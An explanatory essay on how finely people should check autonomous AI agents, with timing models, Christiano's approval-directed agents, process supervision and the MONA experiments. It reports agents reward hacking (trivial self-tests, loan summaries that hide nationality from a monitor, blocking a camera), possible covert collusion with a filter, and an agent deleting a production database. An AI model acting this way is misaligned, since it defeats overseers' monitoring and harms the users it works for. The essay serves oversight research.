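# Small steps and human oversight: what it costs to check an autonomous agent action by action, and when it pays

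## Steps, checks and the person who could do the task alone

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a command, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. In most current agents, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses each action, and ordinary software carries it out. People use agents to write and test programs, fill shopping carts, book travel and turn invoices into spreadsheets. Because these actions change files, accounts and messages that matter to someone, developers usually keep a person involved. That person may set limits beforehand, approve actions as they come up, or inspect the finished result.

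This oversight takes time. Someone has to read what the agent proposes or has done, and the agent usually waits while they do. If the agent works in small steps, each one is easy to understand and approve, but there are more of them, and approving them all can take longer than doing the task by hand. Deciding how finely to check an agent is therefore partly a matter of adding up these times.

### How an agent works

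In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe a cycle that most agents share. The model infers a next step, uses a tool, observes the result and takes it into account in the following step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the run, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

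*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) puts the same cycle into symbols. At step *t* the model works from a context

c_t = (s, q, r_1, a_1, o_1, …, r_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where *s* is the developer's standing instructions, *q* is the problem to solve, and *r*, *a* and *o* are the thoughts, actions and observations so far. From this context the model generates a new thought r_t and then an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t. The loop stops when the agent has solved the problem or has used up its allowance of steps. A *step*, in what follows, is one action that the agent takes before it can observe the result and choose again.

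A person can intervene in this loop before an action runs or after the observation comes back. Approval beforehand can prevent the action. A later check can only discover that something went wrong, although the person then has a real result to judge instead of a proposal. Because each action depends on the observations before it, no one can approve step 7 until step 6 has returned its result. Reviewers who want to look less often must therefore approve a plan, which the agent may depart from, or review a batch of steps that have already run.

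The model only partly determines how large an agent's steps are and where a person intervenes. Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a combination of a model, a harness, an environment and a delegator. The harness is the software around the model that defines the available actions and contains any approval gates. The delegator is the person or institution that sets the goal and grants the authority to pursue it. A developer can put the same model in a harness that permits one click at a time or one that lets it run whole programs.

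### Step size, unit of review and permission scope

Discussions of "fine-grained" control often confuse three things. *Step size* is how much a single step can change. The *unit of review* is what a reviewer judges at one time, which may be a single step, a batch of steps, a plan or a finished result. *Permission scope* is the set of files, accounts, tools and network connections the agent can reach. Narrowing one of these does not narrow the other two.

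Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example that distinguishes the first two. An agent must find out which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their quarterly travel budget. If it works one call at a time, it fetches the list of members and then makes 20 separate expense look-ups, each of which returns 50 to 100 items. The model has to read more than 2,000 items and add them up. Alternatively, the model can write one short Python script that makes all the look-ups, adds up the expenses and compares the totals with the budget limits. The model then receives only the names and figures of the two or three people who overspent.

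The script is a single step because the model receives no results and selects no new action until the script has finished. A person who approves it makes one decision that covers twenty operations, and may not know that there are twenty. The number isn't written in the script, which loops over whatever list of team members the first look-up returns, so the same code would work for a department of two thousand. Expense look-ups only read data, so any harm would depend mostly on who sees it. But if a developer put a payment or an email inside the same loop, one approval would send twenty of them.

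Letting an agent take large steps does not rule out reviewing its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that such a script pauses whenever it calls one of the developer's own tools, and the request passes through the developer's software. The developer could hold each of the twenty calls there until a person approves it. That would lose much of the time the script saves, and a slow reviewer would break the script, because a pending call times out after about four minutes. Anthropic lists tools that need a user's feedback between calls as a weak fit for the method. It also bars scripts from calling its tools for operating a computer screen or a browser.

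Permission scope works differently because it does not depend on anyone reading anything. OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex. One is a sandbox, enforced by the computer's operating system, which limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. The other is an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask, for instance before it goes outside the sandbox. UT Austin teaches students the distinction as two questions about any agent: what can it touch, and when must it ask? Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. They found that 16 let users configure the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 let users write rules about what the agent may do.

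An agent's scope limits the size of its steps, because no step can change what the agent cannot reach, but a step within that scope may still be very large. A step's size here means the size of its effect, which has little to do with how small the action looks. One click on a button that deletes an account is a large step. In July 2025 an agent belonging to the coding service Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. Dividing the agent's work into smaller steps would not have removed that access.

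### A ten-minute task

Suppose a person can do an office task in 10 minutes, and an agent needs 40 steps of 5 seconds each to do it. Each check of the agent's work takes the person 13.3 seconds plus 2.7 seconds for every step it covers. The fixed time is for turning to the request, recalling the task and giving an answer, and the time per step is for reading. A check of one step then takes 16 seconds, and a check of ten steps takes about 40.

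These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and would vary with the person, task and screen layout. There is some evidence that a check takes longer when it covers more steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent and found that a single check was faster when it covered only the most recent steps instead of the whole history. Their study assumed 10 or 20 seconds per step, so the agent in the example is comparatively fast.

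Two kinds of time need separating. *Elapsed time* is the clock time from the start of the task to its correct completion. *Attention time* is the part of it during which a person must be engaged. Assume for now that the agent makes no errors, that it waits while the person checks, and that the person responds to each request at once. If the person checks after every *k* steps, there are 40/*k* checks, and the attention time in seconds is

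(40/k) × (13.3 + 2.7k) = 532/k + 108.

The elapsed time is this figure plus the 200 seconds for which the agent itself is working.

| Arrangement | Checks | Attention time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person does the task alone | none | 10 min | 10 min |
| Agent, unchecked | 0 | none | 3 min 20 s |
| Agent, check after every step | 40 | 10 min 40 s | 14 min |
| Agent, check after every second step | 20 | 6 min 14 s | 9 min 34 s |
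| Agent, check after every tenth step | 4 | 2 min 41 s | 6 min 1 s |
| Agent, one check at the end | 1 | 2 min 1 s | 5 min 21 s |

When the person checks every step, the task takes 14 minutes with the agent, compared with 10 by hand. The person spends almost 11 of those 14 minutes on approvals. Checking each of the 40 steps takes 16 seconds, while doing the work by hand takes an average of 15 seconds a step. Even if the agent worked instantly, the person would need 640 seconds to approve what they could have done in 600.

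One of the eight participants in a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues reached the same conclusion. If they had to check each step, the participant said, "I'd rather do it myself".

The result reverses when the person checks after every tenth step. The task then takes 6 minutes, and the person spends less than 3 on it. The person still reads all 40 steps, which takes 108 seconds under every schedule, but turns to the task only 4 times instead of 40, and each turn takes a fixed amount of time. Most of the saving comes from the first reductions in checking. Going from every step to every second step saves 266 seconds, while going from every tenth step to a single check at the end saves only 40. In this example, checking less often than about every ten steps saves little more time, so doing so would need some other justification.

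Attention time also understates how much of a person's time frequent checks take up. Someone who approves every step has 40 gaps of 5 seconds each, too short to do much else, so in practice the task occupies them for the full 14 minutes. Checking after every tenth step leaves gaps of 50 seconds, which is long enough to answer a message.

The example assumes that the agent never makes an error, so checking only adds time and the unchecked agent is bound to finish first. Real agents do make errors, and an unnoticed error spoils the steps that build on it. If step 3 goes wrong and the person finds out at step 10, the person must work out where the error began, and the agent must then repeat eight steps. Finishing an unchecked run in 3 minutes and 20 seconds is only an advantage if the result is right.

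The table counts only minutes, so it also leaves out harm. Repeating a step takes a few seconds and fixes a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but it does not recall an email sent to the wrong person.

The example also depends on the reviewer reading what they approve. If a bored reviewer clicked "yes" after 2 seconds each time, the 40 checks would take 80 seconds and the whole task would take 4 minutes and 40 seconds. That is faster than any other schedule with checks, but the checks would probably be useless.

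### Three positions and four questions

Supporters of step-by-step approval want a person to see each action before it takes effect, and want each action to be small enough for that person to understand. They accept the extra minutes in order to stop a mistake before it does damage or spreads to later steps.

Others would stop the agent only at chosen points, such as before a payment, a deletion or an action outside its working folder. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* applies this approach to the company's own coding agent, which carries out low-risk everyday actions without stopping but stops for review before higher-risk ones.

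Software can also check the agent's actions while it runs. Often this is an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place. OpenAI offers one in Codex called auto-review, which examines actions that would otherwise need approval and skips routine ones that the sandbox already permits.

A user can move between these positions during a task. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a permission prompt for running a set of software tests. The user can approve this one command, approve it and every later command that begins with the same words, or switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead.

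The positions differ on four questions. The first is how much time small steps add in tasks that people have actually timed. The second is whether people still notice a dangerous action when the requests keep coming. Wang and colleagues describe a programmer who asks for one change to a login system and gets dozens of prompts. They warn of *approval fatigue*, the decline in a person's scrutiny as requests accumulate. The third is whether checking each step is enough even if the reader never tires, since steps that are acceptable one by one may add up to a result that is not. Zhu and Cai raise this possibility for sequences of tool calls, each of which the rules permit. The fourth is when the harm that checking prevents justifies the overhead. Almost eleven minutes of approvals is excessive for a correct grocery order but reasonable for a company's payroll.

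## The case for approving every small action

Approving all 40 steps of the office task takes a person longer than doing the task by hand. Supporters of step-by-step approval can reply that the agent doesn't need to ask 40 times. They want each action to be one the person would approve of after proper thought, and an agent can learn to predict that. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such an agent in 2014, in an essay still online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*.

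### An agent that predicts approval

An *approval-directed agent* considers the actions open to it and estimates, for each one, the score its overseer would give after thinking about it at length, say for a few hours. If S(a) is that hypothetical score for action *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's choice is

a* = argmax_a E[S(a)],

that is, the action with the highest expected score. The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which has a goal such as making a profit and takes whatever action it expects to serve that goal best, whether or not anybody can see why the action works.

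Christiano argues that judging an action is much easier than judging a future. Giving a powerful agent a goal means deciding in advance which outcomes are good, and doing that reliably would in principle require evaluating the whole future of the universe. An overseer who judges actions can start with a simple agent making simple decisions, and improve as the agent does. If something unforeseen happens, the agent does whatever the overseer would most approve of in that situation, which may include correcting a flaw in its own design.

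Small actions matter here because an overseer can examine them in depth. In a chess program, for instance, the overseer could rate decisions about which lines of play to explore instead of rating the final move. A program may make billions of such decisions a second. If each is one the overseer would have endorsed after long thought, the program as a whole can play far better than the overseer. (Christiano also claims that steps approved one by one yield overall behaviour the overseer would approve of, which is a separate matter.)

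He also expects careless oversight to do limited damage. An overseer who is too apathetic to rate actions properly ends up with a mediocre agent, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it. This argument applies to ratings used to train an agent, but not to live approval prompts, where a careless "yes" lets the action run and approval fatigue makes careless answers more likely.

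The way the overseer scores actions also affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent must decide whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer gives the best action a score of 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected score of 0.99, so the agent crosses. Christiano proposes penalising risky guesses, or making the penalty for a wrong crossing match the harm. With a penalty of 1,000 for a collapse, the expected score of crossing falls to about −9, so the agent does not cross. An approval prompt with only "allow" and "deny" buttons collects the simpler 1-or-0 ratings.

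Christiano accepts that the agent's decisions are only as good as those of the weaker judge, agent or overseer, since it acts only when an action looks good to both. A chess agent of this kind plays moves the overseer would judge good, which may not be the best moves. But this overseer is hypothetical and has hours to think, with help from computers, assistants and hindsight, whereas the person in the 40-step task had 16 seconds per step.

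### How often the agent has to ask

In another essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that this oversight need not slow the agent down when it is in use. The agent is trained on the overseer's judgements, and once it can predict them, it can act without waiting. Each judgement can therefore be thorough, with the overseer perhaps spending several hours on a decision that took the agent a minute and asking AI assistants hundreds of questions.

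The expense of oversight moves to training, where it has to be limited. Suppose one judgement costs ten times as much as one decision by the agent. Judging every tenth decision would then double the cost of running the agent, while judging every hundredth would add 10%. Christiano suspects that society could tolerate well-behaved AI that cost 10% more, or perhaps even twice as much, but he aims for a smaller fixed overhead that does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

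To learn from so few judgements, the agent can lean on a cheap signal R, such as how much money it earned. It receives R after every decision. In a random fraction ε of cases the overseer also supplies a score S, and the agent receives a correction of (S − R)/ε on top. Its average reward is

R + ε × (S − R)/ε = S,

so it learns to maximise the overseer's score even though the overseer seldom gives one. The drawback is noise. With ε at 1 in 100, a disagreement of 0.5 between the overseer and the cheap signal arrives as a correction of 50, and an agent learns slowly from rare, violent corrections. Christiano suggests training a second model to predict the overseer's scores and using its predictions as the cheap signal, which makes the corrections smaller as the predictions improve. That helps only as far as the overseer's judgements are predictable. Where they are hard to predict, the agent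 has to ask more often.

### The challenge procedure

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure, and Christiano stresses that programmers could already code it. Each time the system has to act, the procedure uses two learning algorithms, a proposer and a challenger.

1. The proposer suggests an action. In 99 cases out of 100 the system carries it out and moves on.
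2. In the remaining case the challenger looks at the proposal. If it does not object, the system carries out the action and the challenger scores 0.
3. If the challenger objects, the system notifies a human operator and asks her to score both the proposal and the objection.
4. The operator may start any number of further approval-directed agents to help her find and weigh faults in the proposal. These helpers follow the same procedure but never skip the second stage, so a challenger can object to anything they do.
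5. She gives the proposer +1 or −1 depending on whether the action seems a good one, and the challenger +1 or −1 depending on whether it was right to object.
6. The system takes no action on the disputed proposal and asks the proposer for a new one.

The proposer is trained only on the actions the operator scores, so it learns to choose each action as if the operator were going to score it. The challenger gets a reward of 0 for staying silent, 1 for an objection the operator upholds, and −1 for an objection the operator rejects. If the operator will uphold an objection with probability *p*, the average reward for objecting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the challenger should object whenever *p* is above one half.

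In the 40-step task, the system would refer at most 0.4 steps per run to a person. At 16 seconds each, that is about 6 seconds of attention per task, compared with 10 minutes and 40 seconds for live approval. If each of the lavish reviews Christiano has in mind took three hours, the same referral rate could require 72 minutes per task. To reduce that to one minute, the system would have to refer only about one step in 7,200.

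To make this saving, the system carries out 99 of every 100 actions before anyone has looked at them, so any bad action among them takes effect. The only protection is how well the proposer has learned. Partly for this reason, Christiano makes an exception for high-stakes settings in his first essay on Arbital: the agent should sometimes consult the real overseer there, even when it can predict the answer correctly.

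Christiano also acknowledges that the procedure needs AI systems that can explain an action nearly as well as they can choose it, which may be hard for some tasks. For example, training a drone to fly well is easier than training it to explain each movement of its motors to a human operator. The review must also withstand manipulation, and the operator can learn to resist only those attacks that do limited damage when they succeed. Christiano had once recommended that a slightly less intelligent filter process the algorithms' output before the operator saw it. He dropped the idea after realising that the cleverer algorithms might communicate covertly with the filter, and remarked that this might be a bad omen.

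### Supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun for the research organisation Ought, extends the preference for judging actions to machine learning in general. One part of it, *The spectrum* (2022), compares ways to build an adviser on business decisions. A developer could train a neural network on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and reward decisions whose returns look good in hindsight. Or the adviser could imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. An intermediate approach is to imitate human decisions but let an opaque predictor of long-term results choose among those that seem about equally good.

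Ought points out that people can judge a system's reasoning about long-range forecasts, policy decisions or theoretical research even when the outcomes aren't available to train on. A longer-term reason to judge the process is the worry that a system rewarded on a measure of results will learn to game the measure.

*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) put this into practice with language models that carry out parts of a task small enough for a person to understand, and with software that displays the trace of their work. Models at the time were too weak to manage complex tasks in one call, so developers had to break the work up anyway. That argument for small steps is weaker now, because an agent such as Codex works through hundreds of tool calls on its own, and dividing its work into pieces that suit a reader takes extra work.

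A reviewer who sees only a fragment also lacks context. Someone shown step 27, in which an agent pastes an account number into a form, can check that the number has the right format, but may need to know what the agent read at step 4 to tell whether it belongs to the right supplier. Christiano's procedure has the same problem. He assumes that the proposer and the challenger both receive a complete description of the situation, and he calls maintaining that description a subtle part of the proposal.

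Restoring the context takes people a long time. Suppose a new reviewer judges each of the 40 steps and first reads everything the agent has done so far. Together, the reviewers would read 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps instead of 40. At 2.7 seconds per step, plus the fixed 13.3 seconds per check, approval would take about 46 minutes for a task that one person can do in 10. A single reviewer who remembers the earlier steps avoids most of this reading but has to stay with the task throughout.

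The best-known evidence that step-level judgement works comes from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models, which score another model's work. Some learned from labels on each step of a solution, and others from labels on the whole solution. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 attempts at a problem, and those trained on step labels did significantly better at every amount of training data. A large model supplied the step labels in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how much effort it would take people to label them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that labelling steps takes substantial human effort, whereas feedback on results is easier to collect.

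Results from mathematics may also overstate how well the method works elsewhere. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) notes that judgements of steps and judgements of results probably agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this for agents. The study rewarded models only for their verdict on a whole piece of work, then tested whether they had become better at finding the first mistake. On agent tasks, accuracy rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that reason at length before answering and by 2.5 points for one that does not. These gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics. Agents often fail because they omit an action, gather too little evidence or explore to no purpose, so the record may contain no clearly invalid step for a reviewer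 to reject.

### MONA: training on one step at a time

An agent can still learn plans that its judges would reject if they understood them, even when they judge every step. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more numerical reward. *Reward hacking* is earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent hacks spread over several steps, none of which would earn the reward on its own.

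An ordinary agent at step *t* learns to maximise

R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …,

where R is the reward at each step and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. An action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get, including by tampering with whatever measures it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later terms. The agent learns to maximise only

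R_t + S_t,

where S_t is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

A January 2025 update to *thoughts on process based supervision 1* treats MONA as a newer name for process-based supervision. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish the two because process supervision often just means rewarding each step, and an agent that maximizes the total reward over a whole task still has an incentive to set up a hack. To show this, they trained an ordinary agent and a MONA agent on identical rewards in three artificial settings.

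In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but wasn't told to check that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests each wrote for itself, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

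In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor read every summary and penalised references to nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

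The third, *Camera Dropbox*, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the original team released, that the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none.

The researchers also tested agents in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary agents to collude on low prices and MONA agents to compete. Both kinds competed, so there was no hacking to prevent. The researchers attributed the lack of collusion to the learning set-up.

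The loan setting gives the clearest figure for what MONA gives up. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used cash flow alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to that. The ordinary agent exceeded it by using information it was supposed to ignore, so MONA's lower score is no real loss. The serious drawback is that MONA may not learn good strategies that no overseer would recognise. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between Lee Sedol, a champion Go player, and the program AlphaGo. Experts first took the move for a blunder, and an agent that depended on their approval would probably not have learned it.

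David Lindner of the MONA team told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that needing approval would hold agents back less than this suggests. He said he can recognise a great research proposal that he would never have thought of, and he expects agents trained on such judgements to outdo the people who judge them. Filan also doubted the Go example. He said commentators found move 37 strange but seemed to understand it once they saw it, and players could often make sense of other surprising moves by looking about ten moves ahead. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if optimisation is perfect and approval exactly reflects how well the expert would do from each position. Christiano's limit is therefore looser than it sounds, provided that people can judge actions better than they can perform them.

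Much depends on how the overseer judges an action. In one version of the loan experiment, approval for a summary depended on how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision using it. Hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy. Judging by results makes a check more informative, but it also gives the agent a reason to manipulate those results. Filan identified a related danger, that an overseer will approve a plan if they can foresee that it will score well but not that it will do so by bad means. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely.

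Filan also questioned how much of the programming result was due to MONA. A trivial test is still correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would not have marked it down. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher without being told to, as a person might, and acknowledged that the team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness.

The Camera Dropbox result relied on a perfect overseer, which the researchers computed from the best way to play. Heath replaced that overseer with simple classifiers that learned from examples which behaviour to approve.

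| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a small pilot of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath warns that the absence of hacking may mean little, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training could restore the performance or bring the hacking back.

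MONA works through training, so a user cannot add it by approving an agent's actions afterwards. Someone who approves every action of an ordinarily trained agent can still miss a pattern across them, much as the loan monitor did after reading every summary. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of early 2025 systems to improve monitoring first and to keep MONA for more capable agents, or for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable.

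Their advice on step size applies more widely. Designers should shrink each step until they can evaluate it accurately and it is safely below the size that could do unacceptable harm. For a weak agent, that may be quite a long step. In the office task, a script that fills in a whole form may be small enough if the person can read every field before anything leaves the computer.

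## The case for stopping the agent only at chosen points

Supporters of occasional checks want a person to review the work before the agent does something it cannot undo, and otherwise only when checking saves more time than it takes. Most checks would then cover many steps at once, as when a person reads a completed form before it is sent and makes one decision about perhaps a dozen steps. An agent that takes 39 steps to build a spreadsheet on its own copy of the files can make serious mistakes without hurting anyone, so supporters consider it mostly a waste to interrupt it after every step.

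### What products put in front of people

Deployed products differ in how much a person must judge at once. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor can show a single command and wait for an answer before running it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer require a person to approve, edit or reject each call to a given tool. Magentic-UI, which Zhou and colleagues discuss in *When Should Users Check?*, shows users a plan they can correct or reject. The largest unit in common use is a whole session, where the person reviews the result after the agent has finished.

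*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts prompts that stop a command before it runs with branch protection on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. Under branch protection, an agent can make any number of edits to a separate version of the code, but a person must approve the finished change before it joins the main project.

Reviewing a large amount of work at once is only safe if the work doesn't take effect before the review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a snapshot of the files and limits on network access. If the result is bad, the person can discard it and lose only time. When an agent works directly in someone's mailbox, a review at the end of the session comes too late to stop any message it has sent.

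Users can also gradually go from approving single commands to, in effect, approving whole sessions, without quite deciding to. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do without asking, and that the systems they examined have no principled way of narrowing it again.

Permission prompts and checks of the work also serve different purposes. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent products and found that hardly any stopped to let the user confirm that the work so far was right. Most ran the whole task through. Some could hand control to the user, but only when they could not continue, for example because they lacked a password. Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in most of the systems they examined. The two findings are compatible because these prompts are for permitting risky commands, not for checking earlier steps, such as whether the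 agent chose the right dates.

### Stopping before what cannot be undone

Permission matters most when an action is hard to reverse. The model governance framework for AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four occasions for requiring a person's approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any boundary the user has set. According to OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, Operator asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches, and refuses some high-risk operations. Ordinary clicking and scrolling can go ahead without a prompt.

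Bindschaedler and colleagues would require human approval directly before an irreversible action, such as merging code, publishing a translated article or submitting a final draft. They see no need for human review of an agent's other actions. Their design also addresses a weakness in many ordinary approval set-ups, in which the agent holds the key or password that the action requires while the person reviews the change somewhere else. The agent could then act without approval, or the change could differ from the one the person read.

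Bindschaedler and colleagues give the key to a small separate program. Before acting, the program looks up the person's recorded decision and checks that it covers this exact version of the work, the rules in force and the path the agent actually took. If anything doesn't match, the program refuses. It can also reuse an earlier approval, but only when the new case exactly matches the old one on the points the organisation has specified. The researchers tested the design by reconstructing such records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows that it is feasible. They did not compare it with an approval system in use, so they cannot say how much harm it would prevent.

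The harder problem is recognising which actions need a stop. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the person uses the folder, which a rule that looks for forbidden commands does not check. A stricter rule would stop the agent more often, reducing the savings from not checking every action.

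In the 40-step office task, suppose the first 39 steps copy figures from invoices into a spreadsheet and step 40 emails it to the finance office. The rule puts a check before step 40. This adds almost no work, since the person would have checked the result anyway and now does so one step earlier. But if the agent misread the first invoice and treated the others the same way, it will have taken dozens of useless steps before the person looks, using up most of the time even though no one outside has been harmed.

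### How often to check for ordinary mistakes

For mistakes of this kind, the best schedule balances the time a person spends on frequent checks against the work an error can spoil between less frequent ones.

Let *c* be the fixed time for a check. With a check after every *k* steps, this comes to c/k per step. Let *q* be the chance that any one step goes wrong. An interval of *k* steps then contains an error with a probability of about qk, as long as that number is small. The error is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average about k/2 steps come after it and the agent has to do them again. If *r* is the cost of this rework per step, the average interval costs qk × rk/2, which is qrk/2 for each of its *k* steps. Adding the two costs gives

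overhead per step ≈ c/k + qrk/2.

The first term falls as *k* grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −c/k² + qr/2, equals zero, and so the best interval is

k = √(2c/(qr)).

In the running example, *c* is about 13 seconds. After an error, the agent takes 5 seconds to repeat each spoiled step, and the person takes 2.7 seconds to read it again. The person also has to look through the steps before the error to find where it began, which takes 2.7 seconds per step. On average, the error falls halfway through the interval, so there are as many of these earlier steps as spoiled ones. The total is therefore 10.4 seconds per spoiled step, so *r* is about 10.

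The best interval between checks is about 5 steps if one step in ten goes wrong, about 16 if one in a hundred does, and about 51 if one in a thousand does. The last interval is longer than the task, so a single check at the end is enough.

The next table gives the overhead for all 40 steps, in seconds, at each of these error rates. It leaves out the agent's 200 seconds of work and the person's 108 seconds of reading, which are the same for every schedule.

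| Steps between checks | 10% errors | 1% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 522 | 520 |
| 5 | 204 | 114 | 105 |
| 10 | 252 | 72 | 54 |
| 20 | 426 | 66 | 30 |
| 40 | 813 | 93 | 21 |

Checking every step is a poor choice at the two lower error rates, and even at 10% it costs more than twice as much as checking every fifth step. A single check at the end is the worst choice at 10% and the best at 0.1%. The error rate matters most in choosing a schedule, so an argument for any one schedule is incomplete without it.

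The interval between checks does not have to be exact. At an error rate of 1%, the overhead is 72 seconds with checks every 10 steps and 66 seconds with checks every 20, compared with a minimum of about 65. Doubling or halving the best interval adds only about a quarter to the overhead. Because the formula contains a square root, a person would have to misjudge the error rate by a factor of four to be off by that much. For the same reason, an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors should run only ten times as long between checks.

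The formula omits reading time, although reading makes up most of a long check. Reading takes 2.7 seconds per step whatever *k* is, so it doesn't affect which interval is best. Checking less often saves only the fixed time that each check adds.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for language-model agents. The rule also requires each check to take some fixed time, because if the time were purely proportional to the number of steps covered, the best interval would shrink to a single step. An interface that reduces the fixed time therefore strengthens the case for frequent checks. If a good summary of the task cut the fixed time from 13 seconds to 3, the best interval at an error rate of 1% would fall from 16 steps to about 8.

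Reading time does affect how often to check if it grows faster than the number of steps, for instance because the person has to keep more of the history in mind. Long intervals then require extra reading time that the formula ignores, so the person should check more often than it suggests.

The formula is also an approximation, because it allows for one error per interval and assumes that the repeated steps succeed. That assumption is doubtful for an agent that gets one step in ten wrong. At that rate, with a single check at the end, the formula gives 80 repeated steps, but the expected number is about 91 if repeated steps can fail too. Each error also requires another check, but it does so under any schedule, so these extra checks don't affect the comparison, just as reading time doesn't. Allowing for repeated failures shortens the best interval only slightly, from 5.1 steps to 4.8.

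### A rule from mainframe computing

The square root is much older than AI agents. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), worked out how often a long computer job should save its progress. A job that fails has to restart from the last saved point, or checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time on saving, while saving too seldom means repeating more work after a failure. If failures arrive at random, with an average time T_f between them, and saving takes a time T_s, the best time T_c between checkpoints is approximately given by

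T_c² = 2 × T_s × T_f.

This is the same rule in different units. If a step takes *r* seconds, an interval of *k* steps lasts kr seconds and failures occur every r/q seconds on average. Replacing T_s with *c* gives (kr)² = 2cr/q, and dividing by r² gives k² = 2c/(qr).

Young applied his formula to an IBM 360/50 computer that had 19.5 errors a week, or about one every 14.7 hours of running time. Each save took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the formula for fifty years.

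Young assumed that a failure is noticed almost as soon as it happens. That is reasonable for a crash, but an agent that selects the wrong date usually carries on. In one run that Zhou and colleagues observed, the agent's list of actions showed a click on July 4th, while the screen showed July 9th.

A crash destroys the unsaved work that came before it, whereas a silent error spoils only the steps after it. On average each wastes half an interval, so one formula can serve for both. It works for silent errors only if someone can find the faulty step. If they can tell only that the result is wrong, the agent has to return to the last checked point and repeat the whole interval. For the same *r*, this doubles the rework and divides the best interval by √2, so at an error rate of 1% the best interval falls from 16 steps to about 11.

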